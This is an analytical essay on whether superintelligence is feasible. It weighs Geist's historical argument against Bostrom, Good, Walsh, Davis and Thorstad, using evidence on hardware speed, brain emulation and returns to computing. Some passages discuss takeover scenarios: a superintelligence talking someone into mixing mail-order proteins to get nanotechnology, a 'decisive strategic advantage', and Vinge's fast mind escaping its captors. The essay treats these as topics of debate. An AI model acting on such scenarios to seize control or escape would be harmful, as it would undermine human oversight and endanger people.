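# Is superintelligence just a faster brain? The argument from the history of AI

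## Superintelligence and the historical argument against it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human one. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, where he defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This definition excludes narrow systems, which perform well on only one kind of task, such as a program that beats every Go champion. It does not specify how a superintelligence would be created (Bostrom considers genetic engineering and computer emulations of brains as well as AI) or in what way it would be superior. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* describes one form as a mind that does what a human does, only faster.

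Writers differ over which humans a machine has to outperform to count as superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls a system human-level if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine could fall well short of this standard and still meet Bostrom's definition.

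The idea is about half a century older than Bostrom's book. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", thought it more likely than not within the twentieth century, and described the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make". Bostrom quotes that sentence with its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

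In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected such a machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" rather than rely on speed alone. Good estimated that electronic pulses might be a million times faster than the brain's, but thought the machine would probably still have to do an enormous number of things in parallel.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Many writers call this event "the singularity", a name that obscures the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, such as 2<sup>t</sup>, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in equal stretches of time and is always finite. Under hyperbolic growth, such as 1/(1 − t), the growth rate rises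 with the quantity, which goes to infinity as t approaches 1, and this is a singularity in the mathematical sense. No finite system follows a hyperbolic curve all the way. Genewein and colleagues point out that shortages and other frictions normally slow the growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point growth would slow for machines that do AI research.

### Geist's argument

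Bostrom's book found readers well outside philosophy. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, Bill Gates agreed with him, and Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Edward Moore Geist, a historian and then a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, responded with *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (July 30, 2015). He thought that Bostrom's problem was probably not a real one and that the book's solution would fail in any case.

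Geist argues that researchers had learned from sixty years of attempts at AI that intelligence takes far more than "simply deploying a faster mechanical alternative to neurons". The argument can be laid out as six premises and a conclusion.

1. The founders of AI equated intelligence with inference, the procedure by which a program draws conclusions or searches for a solution. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s on that view. A user described a starting state, a goal and a set of rules, and the program looked for steps that shrank the distance between start and goal. Newell and Simon hoped that a few powerful methods of this kind would carry machines past people.

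2. That hope failed, and knowledge turned out to matter more. The General Problem Solver could handle any fully specified symbolic problem, but most practical problems are hard precisely because nobody has fully specified them. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concluded in the 1970s that "almost any inference method will do", since "the power resides in the knowledge". Geist infers that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining its inference algorithms.

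3. Reasoning over more knowledge becomes intractable. By the end of the 1980s theorists had shown that even very simple formal languages for storing facts can, in the worst case, demand exponential time to answer a simple query. With exponential time, each step up in the size of a problem multiplies the work instead of adding to it. A machine might know far more than any person and yet take longer and longer to use what it knew.

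4. Programs that modified themselves needed human guidance. Geist's example is EURISKO, a program whose author, Douglas Lenat, had to weed out its useless ideas and eventually limit its power to change itself.

5. Cleverness cannot replace experiment. Bostrom borrows a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, talks someone into mixing proteins bought by mail order, and so obtains a first crude nanotechnology. Geist objects that real technology comes out of hard work and "countless intermediate failures", and that even smarter-than-human AIs would have to go through them.

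6. Returns to processing power and data diminish, and always will.

7. Superintelligence is therefore "a practical impossibility".

The premises about inference and knowledge cover two ways a machine could become smarter, by reasoning better or by knowing more. Better reasoning gains it little, according to Feigenbaum, and more knowledge slows it down. EURISKO is meant to show that a machine would not solve this problem by itself, and the point about experiment is meant to show that even if it did, what it could do in the world would be limited.

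Geist derives the claim of diminishing returns from the limits that researchers found in the 1980s, so it is hardly a separate premise. Geist offers no measurement of how much a given increase in computing or data improves performance. If the worst-case results matter less in practice than Geist supposes, the claim about returns also loses most of its support.

The evidence is also of very different kinds. An exponential worst case is a mathematical result that will not become outdated, but it applies only to the worst case. The histories of the General Problem Solver and EURISKO cover just two programs. Extending them to every machine anyone could build is a large generalization, and Geist writes only that the history "suggests" the conclusion.

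Part of the argument relied on the state of the art in 2015 and is now badly out of date. Geist conceded that neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) had achieved astonishing results in areas such as machine vision, and cited a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Atari games, but said they had "yet to demonstrate the same sort of reasoning" as EURISKO. By 2026 they had gone well past it. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with, among other work, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for the case with an outside force, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Geist also argued that neural networks store knowledge too, and so face the same trade-off between how much a system can express and how quickly it can use that knowledge. The newer results do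 not directly address this argument.

Geist's history of the idea is also open to question. He says Bostrom's concept rests on "similar discredited assumptions about the nature of thought" to those of the AI pioneers. Some of Bostrom's passages fit this charge, such as the suggestion that a superintelligence might deduce much about the world from logic and a few elementary facts. But the charge doesn't fit Good's argument, which requires only that machines become better than people at designing machines, by whatever method. The method Good had in mind was closer to neural networks than to the General Problem Solver.

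### Three claims that people run together

Geist writes of machines with "demonic powers" and of an "unstoppable" superintelligence that could take over the world overnight. Phrases like these combine three claims: that machines can surpass people in every field, that they would do so in a sudden runaway, and that they would then be nearly all-powerful. A person can accept any one of these without accepting the next. Machines might overtake people through decades of ordinary engineering, without a runaway, and a machine that outdoes every human mathematician might still be unable to seize a government.

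Few of the critics flatly deny that machines can surpass people. Geist says that the technical hurdles "pose no barrier to the creation of human-level AI". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney and one of the best-known sceptics about the singularity, goes further and predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a hostile review by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls Bostrom's opening chapters on the routes to superhuman intelligence the best survey of the material that Davis had seen. The critics' disagreement with Bostrom starts with what he thinks happens afterwards.

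Walsh rejects the idea of runaway growth, which does not follow from self-improvement alone. Suppose a machine starts with an ability of 1, its first redesign adds 1/2, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its ability is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which approaches 2 but never passes it, so the machine improves forever without doubling its ability. If each redesign instead adds a fixed fraction of the machine's current ability, growth is exponential. Good's argument establishes that there would be a next generation, but not how much better it would be, so he was too confident in saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Walsh thinks superhuman machines could come without an explosion, though we might have to "program much of this painfully ourselves".

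Bostrom's defenders accept that the runaway is a chain of separate questions. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists five:

- Will the first superintelligence come from self-improving systems at all?
- How much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to increase itself?
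- Will the gains speed up, or keep stalling?
- Will they spread to other abilities?
- How fast will all this go?

A sceptic needs only one unfavourable answer to block the intelligence explosion, but that answer may only delay superintelligence, not rule it out. In 2026 the question about speed was still open. IFP, an American policy institute, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far that would accelerate AI progress.

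The claim about power has the weakest link to the other two. Davis accuses Bostrom of assuming that large intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", and also doubts the weaker claim that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Brains grew a great deal before humans evolved, but that growth gave no animal control of the planet. Bostrom expects a superintelligent computer to compare to people as people compare to mice, but Davis asks whether the relation might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

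MIRI replied that Bostrom never claims omnipotence. It argued that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power, and that a machine would need only a similar advantage over humans. The correction is fair, since Bostrom's term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead big enough for its owner to become the single decision-maker for the world, which is far short of omnipotence. Still, Davis had some grounds for his complaint. He quotes Bostrom as saying that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, with almost no explanation of how. Genewein and colleagues show that one can expect AI to surpass humans without expecting it to be all-powerful. They think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, but they also say that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient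 nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

AI does not need to be nearly omnipotent to be dangerous either, and Geist agrees. He thought submarine-hunting drones were a more pressing concern than superintelligence because they could upset the nuclear balance and would require little or no technical progress beyond the self-driving cars of 2015.

Geist and Walsh both reject runaway growth in machine intelligence, but they disagree about whether machines will surpass people at all. Geist's article draws a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker one is that technical limits "will likely forestall the sudden emergence of an unstoppable 'superintelligence'", which Walsh could accept. The stronger one is that superintelligence is a practical impossibility. Because Bostrom's definition doesn't require superintelligence to be sudden or unstoppable,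 this conclusion depends on an obstacle that would let machines reach the human level but stop them from getting far beyond it.

It is hard to find a reason among the argument's premises why machine intelligence should stop near the human level. Exponential problems are intractable for people as well as machines. Geist himself says that people rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but guarantee nothing, because no physically attainable computer could solve many of their problems exactly in a reasonable time. A machine could use heuristics too, and perhaps better ones. Research by trial and error slows human scientists just as it would slow an artificial one. Walsh allows that intelligence may have limits, but sees no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to them, and not much reason to suppose that the limits are far above human level.

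## What a faster brain would gain

Geist attacks the idea that a machine could become superintelligent just by replacing neurons with something faster. That idea starts from a comparison of the speeds of brain and computer parts, which Bostrom gives in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor in 2014 went through about 2 billion clock cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange pulses of light at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast.

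Slow parts limit the number of steps a brain can take one after another. Anything it does in under a second uses at most about a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen, so it has to do an enormous number of things at once. Slow signals also limit its size. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain can't be more than 60 centimetres across. Under the same limit, a machine that signals at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres across, about the size of a dwarf planet.

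Bostrom thought superintelligence involved more than speed, which accounts for only two of the ten advantages on his list. A computer can also be larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, and its working memory can hold far more than the four or five items a human's can. Its owners can copy its software, edit the copies and see what changes, and one copy can pass on what it has learned to all the others.

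Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, as the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it, is a large group of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that no human could do, even with unlimited time. Bostrom compares the gap between this last form and humans to the gap between humans and other animals.

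The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they had a clever way to divide the work. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most at the start.

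The simplest speed superintelligence would be a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to behave as the original would. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than the brain it copies would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom as saying that it could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis example fits the speed-up, since four hours would give the emulation about four and a half years of thought. At a speed-up of a million, about a thousand years of thought would fit into one working day.

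Bostrom also imagines the 10,000-fold emulation watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. This is an exaggeration, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. But he is right that the world would seem slow to the emulation, and this would also be a disadvantage. If a colleague took a minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like about a week.

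### Speeding up a dog

The best-known objection to the speed argument comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who popularised the term "singularity" and firmly believed in superintelligence. He called a mind that is only faster than ours "weak superhumanity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) still considers such a mind dangerous, and asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out.

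"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human mind at a higher clock speed. To show the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He was warning people who pictured superintelligence as a fast human, and he thought the future would depend on strong superhumanity.

Walsh instead uses the dog to argue against the singularity. He argues that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed could replace them. Davis makes a similar objection. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do in ten times the time, so in his view running faster only saves time.

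Let p(t) be the chance that a certain mind solves a certain problem after t years of thought. If the same mind runs k times faster, its chance after t calendar years is p(kt). These objections share the point that extra speed moves a mind along its curve more quickly without changing the curve. A dog's curve for chess is flat at zero, and no value of k will raise it. Davis's slow machine has the same curve as the fast one and eventually reaches every point on it.

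Unlike a dog, a person can often keep making progress on a hard problem for years. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof in 1993. At 10,000 times the speed, those seven years would pass in about six hours. The dog argument is therefore weak against a sped-up scientist, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, count the possibility of brain emulation as a reason to doubt the argument. It is much stronger against the idea that faster hardware could let a program with no grasp of a problem solve it.

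Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, suggests that even a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. Until someone simulates a dog and tries this, he argues, the objection is speculation. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. A faster 286 could recognise speech because somebody had already written a program for it to run. The analogy assumes that a dog's brain has something comparable for chess, which is the point in dispute. Yampolskiy also notes that most IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. That is true, but it may only show that IQ tests measure speed along with other things.

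Another weakness in Davis's argument is that people often can't wait. One calendar year of work by the 10,000-fold emulation would take the original person ten thousand years, about twice as long as writing has existed. A thousand people could share the work, but only if it divides into parts they can do separately.

Waiting also fails when there is a deadline or a rival. In 1997, according to a commenter on Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a chess program on an ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the best humans to play as well as they did. IBM's Deep Blue reached about the strength of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by running on a supercomputer. Under a tournament clock, a program that can make use of extra thinking time plays better on a faster machine, so speed can decide who wins even if a slower machine could eventually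 have found every move.

Whether speed alone could make a machine superintelligent depends partly on definitions. Chalmers assumes that a system that only becomes faster has not become more intelligent, while Bostrom counts a much faster human mind as one form of superintelligence. Geist's remark that there is more to intelligence than speed is therefore no objection to Chalmers, who agrees and still takes the intelligence explosion seriously.

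### The speed explosion

Fast minds could also design faster computers, which would make the minds faster still. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He quotes a short version of the argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. After two calendar years their speed doubles, so the next two years of work take them only one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if nothing got in the way. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the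 same four years.

The argument is older than Yudkowsky's article. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, derived a similar runaway from a growing number of artificial researchers. Ray Solomonoff was one of the founders of the mathematical theory of learning from data. His model has two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, with the human community of the time counting as 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. The first equation lets the community grow as fast as the money can buy new members. According to the second, computing becomes cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together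 the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² makes the growth hyperbolic, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. If R is 0.1, meaning that a year's budget at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, this takes about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens that to 4.6 years, while spending a tenth as much lengthens it to only about 21.5.

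Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in scientific equations are usually a sign that the equations break down nearby, and he instead predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. The weak point is the second equation, which assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. Human science may not work like this. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Other readers disputed the cause. The easiest discoveries may have come first, but even then the community's growth would not speed up progress as much as the equation requires.

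Yudkowsky's version has a similar problem. The two years that a doubling took in the 1990s included building factories and testing chips as well as thinking, and a faster designer doesn't speed up the construction of a factory. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and, Chalmers notes, no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends. Solomonoff thought two experts in the same head would achieve more than two in the same room, because people can tell each other only a small part of what they know. The equations don't include this advantage.

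### Clock cycles and thoughts

So far this report has assumed a speed-up of 10,000. The ratio of processor cycles to neural firings is a poor guide to how fast AI systems think, although at ten million it would seem to allow a much larger speed-up. Erdil explains why by following the computation through a graphics chip, the type of processor that runs most large AI models.

The clock on Nvidia's A100 chip ticks more than a billion times a second, but every useful operation takes longer than one tick. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine large tables of numbers. The fastest possible matrix multiplication on the chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds.

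A language model must also do many of these multiplications one after another. It passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which needs the result from the layer below. Erdil assumes 100 layers with two multiplications each, which makes 200 multiplications of 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The model can't start on the next token until it has the previous one, so it can produce at most about 50 tokens a second for each piece of text. The same chip can work on many texts at once, but this doesn't speed up any one of them.

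Erdil was writing when the H100 was Nvidia's latest chip for machine learning, and hardware has become much faster since. In May 2025 the chip maker Cerebras reported running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at more than 2,500 tokens a second for a single user, 50 times Erdil's figure, although Maverick uses only a small part of its network for each token. According to the discussion beneath Erdil's post, a fast typist writes about one word a second, and a model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20. At that rate, 2,500 tokens a second is about 1,000 words a second. That is about 1,000 times the typist's speed, but this advantage is still ten thousand times smaller than the ratio of the parts.

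How quickly a model solves a problem depends on how much it writes as well as how fast, because many models now reason at length in text before they answer. If a model needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning for a problem, the answer takes almost seven minutes at 50 tokens a second and eight seconds at 2,500. A better model might need only a tenth as many tokens and would then finish sooner on the same hardware.

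Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He reasoned that the brain's raw computing power, by one estimate 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But a brain can't use its power in this way. By Erdil's own numbers the models already wrote many times faster than people, so his conclusion goes too far. He is right, though, that nobody should infer the speed of thought from a clock rate.

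Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more careful comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explain the calculation in its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They say that even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They say they want to establish how fast human-style thinking could be in principle, not to predict how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. They treat the transistors of 2025 as a lower bound on what physics allows.

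This claim can be true even if Erdil is right about existing chips, because it depends on how fast transistors switch, not on how those chips arrange them. A commenter on his post who works on AI hardware described a machine that would give every connection in the network its own multiplying circuit, so that no calculation had to wait for a free circuit. For a network with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and the commenter thought it might run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that distance would slow so large a machine. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a circuit that wide can't complete more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The commenter proposed using many small chips with optical links instead, and said that nobody builds such a machine because slower systems that share their circuits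 earn more for the same money.

### How much one neuron does

A neuron may also compute far more than a transistor or a single unit in an artificial network. Vinge reports that a minority of participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons compute much more than most researchers believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Vinge thought that in that case the singularity might never come.

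Neuroscientists have since tested the idea by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron. A neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites, which process the signals before they reach the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes how Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a network needs at least two layers to predict how often a pyramidal neuron (the main type of cell in the cortex) fires. One layer stands for the dendrites and the other for the cell body.

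In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues set a harder task, training networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a rat's cortical neuron millisecond by millisecond. Their main network had seven layers and 9.2 million adjustable numbers, although *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four layers performed almost as well. The result rules out the idea that a neuron is a simple switch, but it applies to a simulated neuron and one kind of network, so a description that needs less computation may exist.

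Human neurons seem to be more complicated still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models of cells from tissue that surgeons removed during operations for epilepsy or tumours. Artificial neural networks of a given depth imitated the human cells less accurately than they imitated similar rat cells. In the models, a human cell could produce about 25 separate electrical spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Some human dendrites respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation that a single standard artificial neuron can't perform.

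All this matters more for the size of an electronic brain than for its top speed. To imitate a neuron with the seven-layer network, a machine has to run seven layers one after another for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. Erdil puts the quickest multiplication on an A100 at 4.5 microseconds, so seven layers take about 32 microseconds. By this rough calculation, even a general-purpose chip could run one such neuron about 30 times faster than a real one, and a special-purpose chip could do better.

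The amount of computation is a much bigger obstacle. Using 9.2 million numbers every millisecond means about 9 billion multiplications a second for each neuron. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so the total is about 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiplications a second. This is 150,000 times the usual estimate for the whole brain that Erdil cites, and running the copy at 10,000 times normal speed would require 10,000 times more. The figure is probably too high, since training a network to imitate a neuron doesn't push it to use as few multiplications as possible. Still, it suggests that copying a brain neuron by neuron and running it thousands of times faster, as in the literal version of the speed argument, would need far more computing than a comparison of clock rates implies.

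### Copying a whole brain

Brain emulation remains a long way behind language models. An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, a model of how each cell responds, and a computer that can run the whole simulation. The maps have improved most. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume, and a wiring diagram doesn't by itself show how each cell will behave.

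Simulations have grown too, though nobody has yet emulated a human brain at any speed. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. It drew on general data about mouse cells instead of copying one particular mouse, and it ran more slowly than a living cortex. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes how a trained artificial network can replace the slow equations of a detailed neuron model, which may help to close the gap in speed.

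Even a perfect emulation would not lead directly to quality superintelligence because, as Chalmers points out, making an accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. He expects emulation to help indirectly, because many fast copies of good researchers could look for other routes, and researchers could modify the copies. For instance, they could add neurons to one area of the cortex and see whether the copy became better at anything, which would be much harder to do in a living brain.

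## How much performance more computing buys

Geist gave no figures for the claim that returns to processing power diminish, but other people have measured the returns. The longest record comes from chess, where researchers can compare programs from 1957 onwards on one scale of playing strength, the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) of the points in a match, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

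A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. A faster machine can look further ahead, but each extra turn multiplies the work. If every position offered ten moves, a program would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much looking extra turns ahead improved a computer's chess. In 1977 he and Joe Condon built Belle, a special-purpose chess computer. By 1980 it examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson had Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that looked one turn further. Looking three turns ahead, it scored 4 points out of 20 against the copy looking four ahead. Looking four ahead, it scored 5.5 against the copy looking five ahead. These scores correspond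 to gaps of about 240 and 170 rating points. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the two gaps really differ, but after a larger series Thompson concluded that the gains from looking further ahead shrank above a rating of about 2,000. Below that level, his rule of thumb was that each doubling of speed added 100 points.

IBM's Deep Blue took the same approach much further. IBM's *Deep Blue* records that the machine was evaluating 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, 1,250 times as many as Belle. Its designers had expected to gain 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed. Thompson guessed that Belle played at about 2,300, so at that rate Deep Blue should have reached about 2,900, a little above Kasparov's rating.

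The gains are smaller at higher speeds. Enthusiasts have had the 2013 program Houdini 3 play against copies of itself that searched half as many positions. Doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move added 303 rating points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Part of the reason is that nobody can play better than perfectly, and two nearly perfect players draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together.

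### Better machines and better programs

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from only the rules by playing millions of games against itself. It beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, winning 28 games out of 100 and drawing the rest. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many.

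AlphaZero didn't win with less computing, however. It ran each position through a neural network, which took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation, and it had trained for about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. Its victory shows that the number of positions searched is a poor measure of a chess program's strength, because a program that judges positions better can win while searching far fewer of them.

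Neil Thompson of MIT, Ge and Manso estimated how much of the progress came from hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). In their data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, the computing power that programs used grew by 38% a year and their ratings rose by about 38 points a year. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The paper attributes the rest to other factors, including better algorithms.

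This split probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programs improved while computers got faster, so a line relating rating to computing also reflects improvements in the programs. A cleaner test is to run a new program on an old machine. Thompson and colleagues mention one such experiment, which found that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Such a machine can examine only a few thousand positions a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue. Old programs also play much better on new machines. Progress in hardware and software was therefore large, and no single percentage describes the contribution of either.

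### Equal steps at ten times the price

Thompson and colleagues also studied Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted the formula

performance = a + b log₁₀(computing),

in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount, b. Each equal step in performance therefore costs ten times as much computing as the one before.

| Field | Measure | Effect of ten times the computing | Variation that computing accounts for |
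| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error in forecast temperature | 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

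The evidence is strongest for weather forecasting. The American weather agency's error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The agency tests whether longer calculations improve a forecast before it pays for a bigger computer. More detailed forecasts are expensive because doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing.

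The other results are less reliable. The figure for protein folding comes from only five programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. The oil figure can't hold for long, since three tenfold increases in computing would push BP's success rate above 100%. Computing accounts for much less of the variation in Go performance, where a new search method produced a large jump in 2006.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses these results to argue against the intelligence explosion. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing. Suppose it grows with the logarithm of computing,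 as in the formula above. If 10<sup>10</sup> units of computing give an intelligence of 10, an intelligence of 20 takes 10<sup>20</sup> units and one of 40 takes 10<sup>40</sup>. Even steady exponential growth in intelligence would then require computing to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster still.

The argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are a candidate. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. The 242 points that come with ten times the computing therefore multiply a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Measured by odds, the same programs grow exponentially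 stronger as computing grows exponentially. Thorstad would still be right that strength grows less than proportionally to computing.

Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. To tell whether progress is exponential or slowing, we need units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and no existing measure has them. Another problem with the scores for protein folding and oil wells is that they stop at 100, so they couldn't show exponential growth however good the programs became.

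The choice of scale matters less for Geist's conclusion. A logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, and the formula doesn't flatten at the human level. Thompson and colleagues put the best chess program of 2021 at 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, a program equal to Carlsen would need about 560 times the computing to gain that lead, and would then score 98% against him. Diminishing returns increased the computing needed for this lead but didn't prevent it, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they would. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then quickly go far beyond it.

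### Scaling laws

Language models have a similar record of their own. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token of a text, and they measure its error, or loss, by how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error falls smoothly as computing grows, over many orders of magnitude. Their scaling law has the form

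L(C) = (C₀/C)<sup>α</sup>,

where L is the error, C is the computing used in training, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05.

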